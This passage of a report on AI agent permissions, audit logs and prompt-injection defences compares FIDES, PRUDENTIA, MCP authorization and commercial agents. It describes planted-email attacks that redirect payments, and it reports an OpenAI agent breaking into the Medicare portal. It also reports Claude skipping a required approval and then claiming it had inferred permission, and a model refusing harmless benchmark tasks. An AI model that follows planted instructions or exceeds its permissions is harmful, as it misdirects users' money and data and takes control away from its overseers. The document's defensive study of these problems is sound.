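| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
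| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the tasks that the labels alone had blocked, but FIDES still finished only about half on average. In banking, many tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says. FIDES blocks these as intended, because opening the file makes the next payment untrusted. The agent that has to carry out Alice's email would run into the same problem. Travel results were low because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

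The zero may not apply to the invoice example. According to Costa and colleagues, the policies in these tests checked whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to call a tool, but did not check the tool's arguments. A payment that the planner chose without reading the mail could therefore still contain an account number from the mail. FIDES can require a trusted recipient, but somebody has to write that rule, just as somebody has to list the recipient as a protected argument in AgentCap.

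CaMeL and FIDES thus both reduced successful AgentDojo attacks to zero without checking the recipient. This suggests that the benchmark's planted instructions mostly add an action and rarely change a value in an action the user wanted. A good AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence that a system would stop the invoice attack.

### Asking a person when a check fails

A blocked call doesn't have to end the task, because the user can approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that earlier evaluations overstated how much information-flow control limits agents, because they compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that could do anything. Many real agents already ask before every consequential action, so a fairer evaluation would measure how many of those requests the information-flow labels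 make unnecessary.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked each time could complete 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, while FIDES could complete 50.1%. Across all the tasks each agent finished, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run and FIDES needed 18.8.

Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the policies to help it avoid breaking them. It completed 59.1% of the tasks with no approvals. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that CaMeL and FIDES fix their policies in the design of the system, whereas PRUDENTIA lets a user influence them while the agent runs.

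PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to declare a whole piece of text trustworthy. If an email lists ten tasks, one such approval replaces ten separate ones. But the approval covers everything in the email, so if someone has planted an eleventh task, a user who skims the email and approves it makes that task trusted too.

All these agents are as secure as claimed only if a person refuses every harmful call that the policy sends for approval. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. People may pay more attention if they get fewer requests, but Kolluri and colleagues did not test this with real users. They counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed a person would give them.

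### How strong is the evidence?

Each of Suresh and Gao's figures comes from a single run. GPT-4o's loss of 3.1 points on AgentDojo amounts to three tasks, so another run could easily give a different number. The fall in successful attacks, from about 433 to about 48, is far too large to be chance. Even when no attack succeeds in 949 cases, Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the benchmark.

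The choice of policies and labels probably matters more than chance. Suresh and Gao wrote no rules against particular attack texts, but they knew the tools and the users' tasks. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's list of the right tool for each task, which a company writing a policy for its own staff would not have. Costa and colleagues went further and labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that no attack could arrive through a field they had forgotten to label, which is one way attacks got past AgentCap.

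These results depend partly on the age of the models tested. Much of the evidence for Progent, FIDES and AgentCap comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models follow fewer planted instructions, so an external check has less to stop, but they also cope better with hidden variables and fixed plans. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so the benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL adds anything for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model is immune to attacks in general, because larger competitions have found successful attacks on every leading model they tested. Test conditions also matter. GPT-5.4 fell for a third of the attacks in Suresh and Gao's tests, where it ran with its reasoning turned off.

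Newer models may also recognise the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless AgentDojo tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the simulated environment with attacks. If so, the model's AgentDojo results are weaker evidence of how it would treat an ordinary inbox.

All the attacks in these comparisons came from fixed sets, which are an easier test than attacks tailored to a particular defence. The developers of each system also ran most of its tests. The main exception is the rerun of Progent by a rival team, Suresh and Gao, who got a noticeably worse result. A more convincing test would have one team write the policy from the tool descriptions alone, and a second team choose the user's tasks and the attacks.

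## What can an audit trail of privilege use prove?

Some attacks get past every check described so far. If the electricity company says it never received its 120 euros, the user, her bank and the company running the agent will want to know what happened. They can find out from an audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of permission decisions and the actions taken under them. This works only if the trail contains the right details and nobody has altered it.

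### What an entry needs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that records eight things about each action: the call the model proposed, the rules applied to it, any human approval, the call that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions in use and the agent that delegated the work. The system leaves out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and may contain private material, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

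The attempted theft and the real payment might produce the three entries below. Each would also name the user, the invoice agent she delegated to, the session and the version of the policy.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 13:59:48 | 14:00:00 | 14:00:02 |
| **Requested call** | Pay the stranger's account 120 euros | Pay the electricity company 120 euros | The call in entry 2 |
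| **Decision** | Refused | Allowed, with token 7f3a | Already made |
| **Rule and reason** | The account number appeared only in an email | Saved payee, and within the 120-euro limit | As in entry 2 |
| **Executed call** | None | None yet | Transfer of 120 euros to the company's account number |
| **Outcome** | No payment | Not yet known | The bank confirmed the transfer |

The outcome has its own entry because the bank replies after the decision, and nobody should edit an entry once it is in the log. If the connection drops before the bank replies, entry 3 should record the outcome as unknown, as Zhang's Agent libOS does.

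Without entry 1, nobody would know that a planted email had misled the agent. Recording both the requested and the executed call helps locate a fault. If someone had changed the electricity company's saved account number just before the payment, entry 2 would still name the company, but entry 3 would contain the wrong number, so investigators would know to check the list of payees.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the entry for a command that had been checked against a particular rule. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct entry. They designed both the incident and the queries themselves, and they didn't compare their system with a mature audit product.

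### Who asked and who acted

Vuppala's warning about shared administrator accounts also applies to payments. If a company's finance assistant pays bills for forty employees through one service account, only that account appears in the bank's log. The company can try to match a payment to a request in its own log by comparing times, but this becomes guesswork when several employees use the assistant at once.

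If the assistant instead logs in as the employee, the bank can't distinguish her payments from the assistant's. An entry therefore needs to name the employee, the assistant, and any agents in between to meet Dantuluri and Sundi's test of an attributable audit trail.

Even a complete list of names doesn't prove that the employee wanted the payment. A record of her approval is better evidence, but an operator could type her name into the approval field afterwards. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that this field contain a signature or token tying the approver to the specific action.

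### Making the decision and its record together

A log can be wrong without anyone tampering with it. If a program makes a decision and leaves the logging to a separate step, a programmer may forget that step in one part of the code, or the logging code may reconstruct the details incorrectly. Suresh and Gao avoid this in AgentCap by making the decision and its record in the same branch of code, from the same values. In outline:

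```
if every condition holds:
    record = log("allowed", agent, permission, purpose, token_id)
    token  = sign(token fields, record_id)
else:
    log("refused", agent, permission, reason)
```

The policy engine puts the record's identifier into the token before signing it, so nobody can later link the token to a different record without invalidating the signature. A bank that kept the token could ask the company for the matching record. If the company couldn't produce it, the bank would have good reason to suspect that someone had deleted it.

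The shared log records tokens issued, requests refused, authority delegated and authority withdrawn after anomalies. An entry for an issued token proves that the agent had permission to pay, but proof that it did pay has to come from the gateway or the bank. The signed identifier doesn't protect the contents of the record, so someone with access to the log could change the reason for a decision without changing the identifier.

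### A chain of hashes

A hash chain makes that kind of edit detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". With invented and much shortened hashes, the invoice log might look like this:

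```
                           stored in     recomputed after
                           the log       an edit to entry 1
h0 = "GENESIS"             GENESIS       GENESIS
h1 = H(h0, entry 1)        9c41          5f12
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)        27e8          e3a7
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)        b05d          61c9
```

Suppose an employee of the company running the agent wants to hide the attempted theft and changes the recipient in entry 1 from the stranger to the landlord. Anyone who checks the log will compute 5f12 for h1, find 9c41 stored there, and know that something before that point has changed. If the employee replaces the stored h1 with 5f12, the mismatch moves to h2, because h2 depends on h1.

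However, the hash function uses no secret key, so if the employee can rewrite the whole log, they can also recompute every hash and produce a consistent chain ending in 61c9. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original last hash, b05d, could then detect the change.

### Missing entries

Removing entries from the end of a chain is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain, and it looks as if the agent got permission to pay but never used it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Checking the chain exposed both kinds of change at nine positions but missed them at the last event, because no later event referred to it.

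A chain also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. If the agent gets around the enforcement point, or the logging software fails, the remaining entries still link correctly. OpenAI described a logging failure of this kind on its status page, affecting the audit log for its developer platform. In November 2025, the company split one service into several and set a configuration value incorrectly for one of them. Audit events from that service then disappeared. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

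Numbering the entries helps only if the software assigns a number before the entry can get lost. Comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps is more reliable. A payment on the user's bank statement with no matching entry in the agent's log shows that the log is incomplete, even if every hash is correct. But an agent that only reads a file may leave no trace outside its own log.

### Outside copies and signed receipts

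The simplest protection against a rewritten chain is to send the latest hash to someone the operator doesn't control. Once the user's bank has b05d, it can prove if the company changes or removes any of the three entries. Entries written after the latest hash was sent remain unprotected, so sending the hash more often leaves fewer entries exposed. If an attacker takes over the computer that writes the log, the hashes already sent still protect the entries they cover, but the attacker can make the computer log false entries from then on.

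A signature shows who wrote an entry, which a hash can't do. Coetzee's draft for transaction-bound tokens includes signed receipts, which an enforcement point issues whenever it makes a decision, including a refusal. A receipt contains the decision, the rule behind it, the time, and hashes of the token and the policy version. The key that signs receipts must be different from the one used to issue tokens. If the user keeps the receipt for entry 1, the company can't later deny that it refused the payment, although it could still sign a receipt that contains false information.

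Coetzee also requires each receipt to distinguish a violation from an unavailable service. Ten refusals may point to an attack if the recipients were forbidden, or to an outage if the bank couldn't load its list of revoked tokens. The operator must decide in advance whether to stop the agent if the log itself is unreachable or store the receipts locally until the log returns.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a hash chain, an auditor has to recompute every later hash as well, which usually means reading the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, covers everything. For the three invoice entries and a fourth:

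```
a = H(entry 1)    b = H(entry 2)    c = H(entry 3)    d = H(entry 4)

ab = H(a, b)                        cd = H(c, d)

root = H(ab, cd)
```

Suppose the bank has the root and the user wants to prove that entry 2 is in the log. She gives the bank entry 2 and the hashes a and cd. The bank computes b from the entry, then ab, then the root, and compares the result with its own copy. It doesn't need to read the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such trees to agents' actions, cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes.

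A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and give the bank one root and the user another. Each log would pass every internal check. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither a chain nor a Merkle tree alone detected any of ten such forks, but comparing the roots with copies on a public blockchain exposed all ten. In Coetzee's design, an outside witness instead signs each root after checking that the new log extends the old one.

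An audit trail often doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's internal audits, and they accept that a shared witness or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree on one. They think a blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party.

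### Writing logs and reading them

Writing a protected log takes little time or storage. The complete system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 51 megabytes per 100,000 events. Plain logging took 272 bytes per event. Publishing one root for every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads.

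*AuditWeave* (2026), another logging system, recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. It took 93 times as long as a program that only added each event to a list in memory, but adding an item to a list takes almost no time. Neither system would noticeably slow an agent that is waiting for a language model or a bank.

Reading the logs is far more expensive. After its agents attacked several outside organisations in 2026, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the search uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs and costs more than 500,000 US dollars a day.

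### The Medicare portal

One of the incidents OpenAI found involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

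OpenAI learned of the access in August while reviewing its training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The tabled documents show that its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

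According to the email, the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI must therefore have kept records detailed enough to reconstruct individual steps weeks later, and it offered to provide supporting evidence.

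OpenAI also said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's records are complete, and the published accounts don't establish whether they are complete or protected from later changes. The portal's logs could provide an independent check if they recorded the agent's requests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

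An operator can also refuse to share its logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give two members of the US Congress the logs of a separate July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A copy of the logs' hash held outside OpenAI would not have helped them, because nobody can recover a log from its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that the parties need a separate agreement about who stores the log entries and when the entries must be disclosed.

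OpenAI's records also did not prevent the breach. An enforcement point could have prevented it, but only with a rule that blocked the portal or limited the requests the agent could send to it. A list of permitted websites that included the portal would not have stopped the agent's instructions, because the agent sent them through the portal's public interface.

Faster detection can still limit the harm. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. The agent had got in, but the state could start its own investigation within days.

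### Privacy and the duty to keep records

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute also contains information worth stealing. Someone who stole the invoice agent's log would learn whom the user pays, and might learn from a log of its mail searches that she is ill. For this reason, Coetzee's receipts contain only hashes and references, with no personal data. But an investigator can't learn the stranger's account number from a hash, so somebody still has to keep a record of the original call.

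A hash doesn't always hide the data it was computed from. Coetzee's design hashes a declared payment without a secret, so someone who suspects that the user paid a particular clinic 80 euros can hash that payment and compare the two hashes. This works only if they guess every detail exactly, but a regular payment from a known account may be easy to guess.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full details of each event and store them apart from the hash chain. Each event has its own key, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the software derives these keys from a shared key for the whole batch, and a court that obtained the batch key could read everything in the batch. The tool's name and the time also stay unencrypted, and these alone can be revealing if the tool books medical appointments.

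Deleting personal data from a tamper-evident log is awkward because removing an entry breaks the chain. The operator can instead destroy the key to an event's details, which makes them unreadable and leaves the chain intact. It also has to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could otherwise use that key to derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data and whether the remaining details still identify someone.

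The EU also requires some operators to keep logs. Article 12 of its AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, though Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not require cryptographic tamper evidence. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An agent that pays one household's electricity bill probably doesn't count as high-risk, so its user would depend on records that the operator and the bank choose to keep or must keep under other laws.

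## How much of this do current standards and products provide?

A user who wants to limit an invoice agent today depends largely on the controls that her bank, the agent's maker and the agent's framework provide. Published standards can describe a single payment and tie a token to one service. But the agent frameworks that researchers examined in 2026 don't check a payment's recipient by default, and the commercial agents they tested gave users only rough control.

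### How an MCP client gets a token

MCP had no authorization rules when it launched in November 2024. Every revision since has added or changed some. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) still listed the July 2026 revision as the latest in mid-November. If a bank offers a payment tool through an MCP server, the client gets tokens from an authorization server, and the MCP server accepts or refuses them. The bank can run the authorization server itself or leave it to another company.

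The first connection works like this:

1. The client calls the bank's server without a token. The server refuses and points to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by giving the address of a public document that describes it.
3. The client opens the user's browser, and she approves the requested scopes.
4. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client must also present a secret it created beforehand, so a thief can't use a copied code.
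5. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the bank's server.

The July revision added a check to step 4. A client may deal with several authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into handing over a code issued by another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must now compare any issuer name in the response with the one it recorded at the start. The authorization server doesn't yet have to include its name. If the server omits its name and never advertised that it would send one, the client skips the check.

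### A token for one server

Suppose the agent also uses a calendar server run by an attacker. The calendar server falsely names the bank's authorization server as its own. The client then gets a token from the bank's authorization server and sends it to the attacker, who tries to make payments with it.

RFC 8707, an internet standard from 2020, lets the client prevent this by stating which server it wants the token for. The client adds a `resource` parameter containing the calendar server's address, so the token is valid only there and the bank's server rejects it. MCP clients must send the parameter both when they ask for the user's approval and when they collect the token.

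Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires every server to reject tokens meant for a different one. This second rule matters because an authorization server might not support the parameter and might issue a token that names no server. A server also must not forward a client's token to another service, so if the bank's MCP server calls a separate payment system, it needs a separate token.

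These rules control where a token works, but they don't stop text from one server from influencing calls to another. The attacker's calendar can return an appointment containing an instruction to pay a stranger. If the model follows it, the client attaches a valid token for the bank. Dhamsania cites a test by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which 78.3% of attacks succeeded against an agent connected to five MCP servers. The article gives no figure for an agent with one server, so it isn't clear how much the other four raised the success rate.

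### What MCP leaves to the application

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and its authorization rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take credentials from its environment. In practice, these are often long-lived keys, and the agent may be able to read them.

The bank also has to decide what its scopes cover. A server may choose which scope to require based on a call's arguments, as with the 135-euro payment, but it doesn't have to do so or check the recipient. The rule for first requests can make this worse, because if the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but if a bank publishes all its scopes there, clients will ask for all of them.

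Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, but they don't have to. Each token works on only one server, but it is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it there. In their August roadmap, MCP's maintainers prioritized finishing support for DPoP, which would tie a token to the client's key (Model Context Protocol). They also acknowledged that the current rules are designed for cases where a person is present to approve access in a browser. There is still no standard method for agents to work for an absent user or pass narrower authority to sub-agents.

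The July revision of MCP has detailed rules for obtaining and checking tokens, so Dhamsania is too harsh on it in concluding that MCP never standardised how to prove who is calling or what they may access. But the conclusion fairly describes many servers in use. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, a German company's press text, summarises a preprint from Fudan University that found 7,973 reachable MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (about 41%) required no authentication to use their tools. Some may be public on purpose, for example to search documentation. But the researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

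The preprint appeared in May, before the July revision. In 96.6% of the tested servers, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets unknown clients register themselves. The July revision deprecates this method but keeps it available for older authorization servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced on the day of the release that the company was rolling out support across its products. The old flaws will remain until server operators update their servers too.

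### Naming one payment in a request

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label, such as `payments`, whose meaning the service fixes in advance. A bank could create a scope for paying the electricity company exactly 120 euros, but it would need a new one for the next bill, and no other software could interpret these scopes.

RFC 9396, published in 2023, solves this with Rich Authorization Requests. The client sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For the invoice, the two kinds of request might look like this:

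```
ordinary scope:          payments

authorization_details:   [ { "type":       "bill_payment",
                             "actions":    ["pay"],
                             "identifier": "current account",
                             "payee":      "ELECTRICITY",
                             "amount":     "120.00 EUR" } ]
```

The standard supplies general fields, including the action and the resource's identifier. Each service defines its own request types and any other fields they need, so `bill_payment`, `payee` and `amount` are made up for this example. The authorization server must reject a type it doesn't know. If it knows the type, it can show the user the payee and amount and, after she approves, pass the same details to the bank with the token. The bank then refuses any payment that doesn't match them.

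This gives a standard OAuth token most of the useful fields in the capability token described earlier. The token isn't automatically limited to one use, so the bank would have to build that limit into the `bill_payment` type. The client fills in the request, so a misled agent can submit an equally detailed request to pay the stranger, but the user is more likely to notice the problem than with a scope called `payments`.

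The standards that MCP's July revision builds on don't include RFC 9396. A bank could still support it, but couldn't expect an ordinary MCP client to send requests that use it.

### Four frameworks and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi derived eight requirements from their test for agent systems, and compared the default behaviour of three agent frameworks and MCP against them. They used a different method for each kind of evidence:

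- They ran LangGraph 1.2.10, with a script in place of the model.
- They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5.
- They judged MCP by reading its July specification.

The script generated forbidden calls, and LangGraph executed them. This shows what happens once a model has been misled, but it doesn't measure how often a model would be misled.

The table includes two sets of grades for MCP because Dantuluri and Sundi graded it once alongside the frameworks and again alongside other standards.

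| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP, among frameworks | MCP, among standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | No | Partial | Partial |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | No | No | No |
| Stolen tokens useless to a thief | No | Partial | Partial |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | Partial | No |
| Revocation that takes effect promptly | No | Partial | No |
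| Complete, tamper-evident audit trail | No | No | Partial |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partial | Partial |

The two sets differ on three requirements, so the exact score for MCP is not very reliable. The "yes" for short-lived credentials is also generous, since the specification only recommends them. Neither problem affects the result for the three frameworks, which provide none of the eight requirements by default. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, and a developer can add one, such as Progent or AgentCap.

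Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and token formats, including OAuth, token exchange, DPoP, macaroons and Biscuit. They graded none as fully providing prompt revocation or a complete audit trail, so a developer who combined all nine would still have to build parts of both. They argue that the necessary standards are mature and that nobody has combined them for delegation between agents, but their own grades suggest that more is missing.

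An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic supports the finding about frameworks. It covered three toolkits, of which only LangGraph is also on Dantuluri and Sundi's list, and none of them checked each call's arguments by default. In a demonstration, an unauthorised payout went through under LangChain's default settings. Mellafe Zuvic then put a gate called ScopeGate in front of the tools. It checks each call's scope and authorisation, caps the amount, guards against duplicate payments and blocks anything not explicitly allowed.

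ScopeGate refused the same payout and resisted all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten calls are too few to estimate the rate of false denials well. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten would still allow all ten about a third of the time.

### What researchers have proposed

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eight came from peer-reviewed publications, 12 from preprints and one from an open-source project. Three aims recurred: reducing the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language (12 systems); writing rules in a formal notation (11); and enforcing rules without leaving the decision to a model (12).

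*How Agents Ask for Permission* concludes that no system achieved all three aims. That may be slightly too strong, because it lists FORGE under each one. Progent also comes close, since a model can write its first policy, but the survey doesn't list it among the low-effort systems. One reason to be strict is that when a model turns a plain sentence into a formal rule, the software will enforce that rule exactly, including any mistake in it.

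A more common problem was the lack of a clear way to alter or revoke a permission after setting it. Only six of the 21 systems clearly gave users one, and two of those, including MiniScope, allowed changes only between sessions. No system had a formal proof that its enforcement code was correct, although that code is usually a small part of an agent and so a practical place to start formal verification.

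### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tried five products in late May and early June 2026. They set permissions through the ordinary interface and watched what the agents did.

| Product | How the user controlled it | What she could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | She approved every action covered by a permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | She had no permission settings for its remote browser | Stop it from opening Gmail there |
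| Claude chatbot | She chose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Make "Needs approval" always ask her |
| Claude Cowork | She approved access, for example to a folder | Withdraw that access from an existing session |
| Codex | She answered prompts, or turned on review by a model | Turn on review for some tools only |

The most surprising result came from Claude, which created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. When the researchers questioned it, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but the user had no setting between this hidden review and blocking the tool completely.

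Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had a different fault. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and regained access when the user reopened them. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently revoke this access only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app.

None of the five products offered anything like a rule allowing payment of one amount to one payee. Users instead had to rely on frequent prompts or a reviewing model they could not fully control. Because the products are closed, the researchers could observe their behaviour but not the rules behind it. The findings describe the versions available in early June, and the researchers warn that such products change quickly.

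Anthropic later added support for MCP's July revision, which affects how Claude obtains tokens but not when it asks the user. In August, it also made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which is not one of the five products, though users can turn the mode off. Neither of these public changes fixes the faults found in the Claude chatbot or Cowork.

### Standards, drafts and guidance

The documents that apply to agent permissions differ greatly in status.

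| Status in autumn 2026 | Documents |
|---|---|
| Published internet standards | Token exchange (RFC 8693), tokens for one server (RFC 8707), Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), DPoP (RFC 9449) |
| Industry specification in use | MCP's July revision |
| Unfinished internet drafts | OAuth 2.1, Transaction Tokens, Niyikiza's and Coetzee's token designs |
| Voluntary US government guidance | NIST's design tenets for agent identity, incident practices from three agencies |
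| Planned | NIST's practice guide |

These categories overlap. For instance, MCP requires authorization servers to follow OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. Banks also don't have to use a standard just because it has been published.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and guidance, began its work on agent permissions with a draft concept paper in February 2026. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project on the subject. NIST (2026) asked the public which standards they already used, how agents differed from other software and how to limit prompt injection, and it received more than 600 responses.

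NIST followed with a blog post in August. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, says NIST warned about long-lived keys, approval fatigue and lending an agent the user's own credentials. NIST described one alternative to repeated approvals, a "flight plan" that sets out in advance what an agent may do, so that software can stop it if it departs from the plan. It also listed tools for finer control, including Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens.

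On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include giving each agent its own identity, keeping its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and recording its actions where it can't alter them. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This is close to the standard that Dantuluri and Sundi set, and NIST accepts that present technology doesn't yet meet every tenet. The project is meant to end with a practice guide based on working demonstrations. For now, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since a September executive order.)

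On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices recommend that organisations use least privilege and a monitored gateway that allows only listed network destinations, and that they expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

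The practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant action that nobody instructed, and they count an attacker's planted text as an instruction. By that definition, the deletion of PocketOS's database would probably be a control incident, while a payment to the stranger would not, even though the same narrow permissions would help against both.
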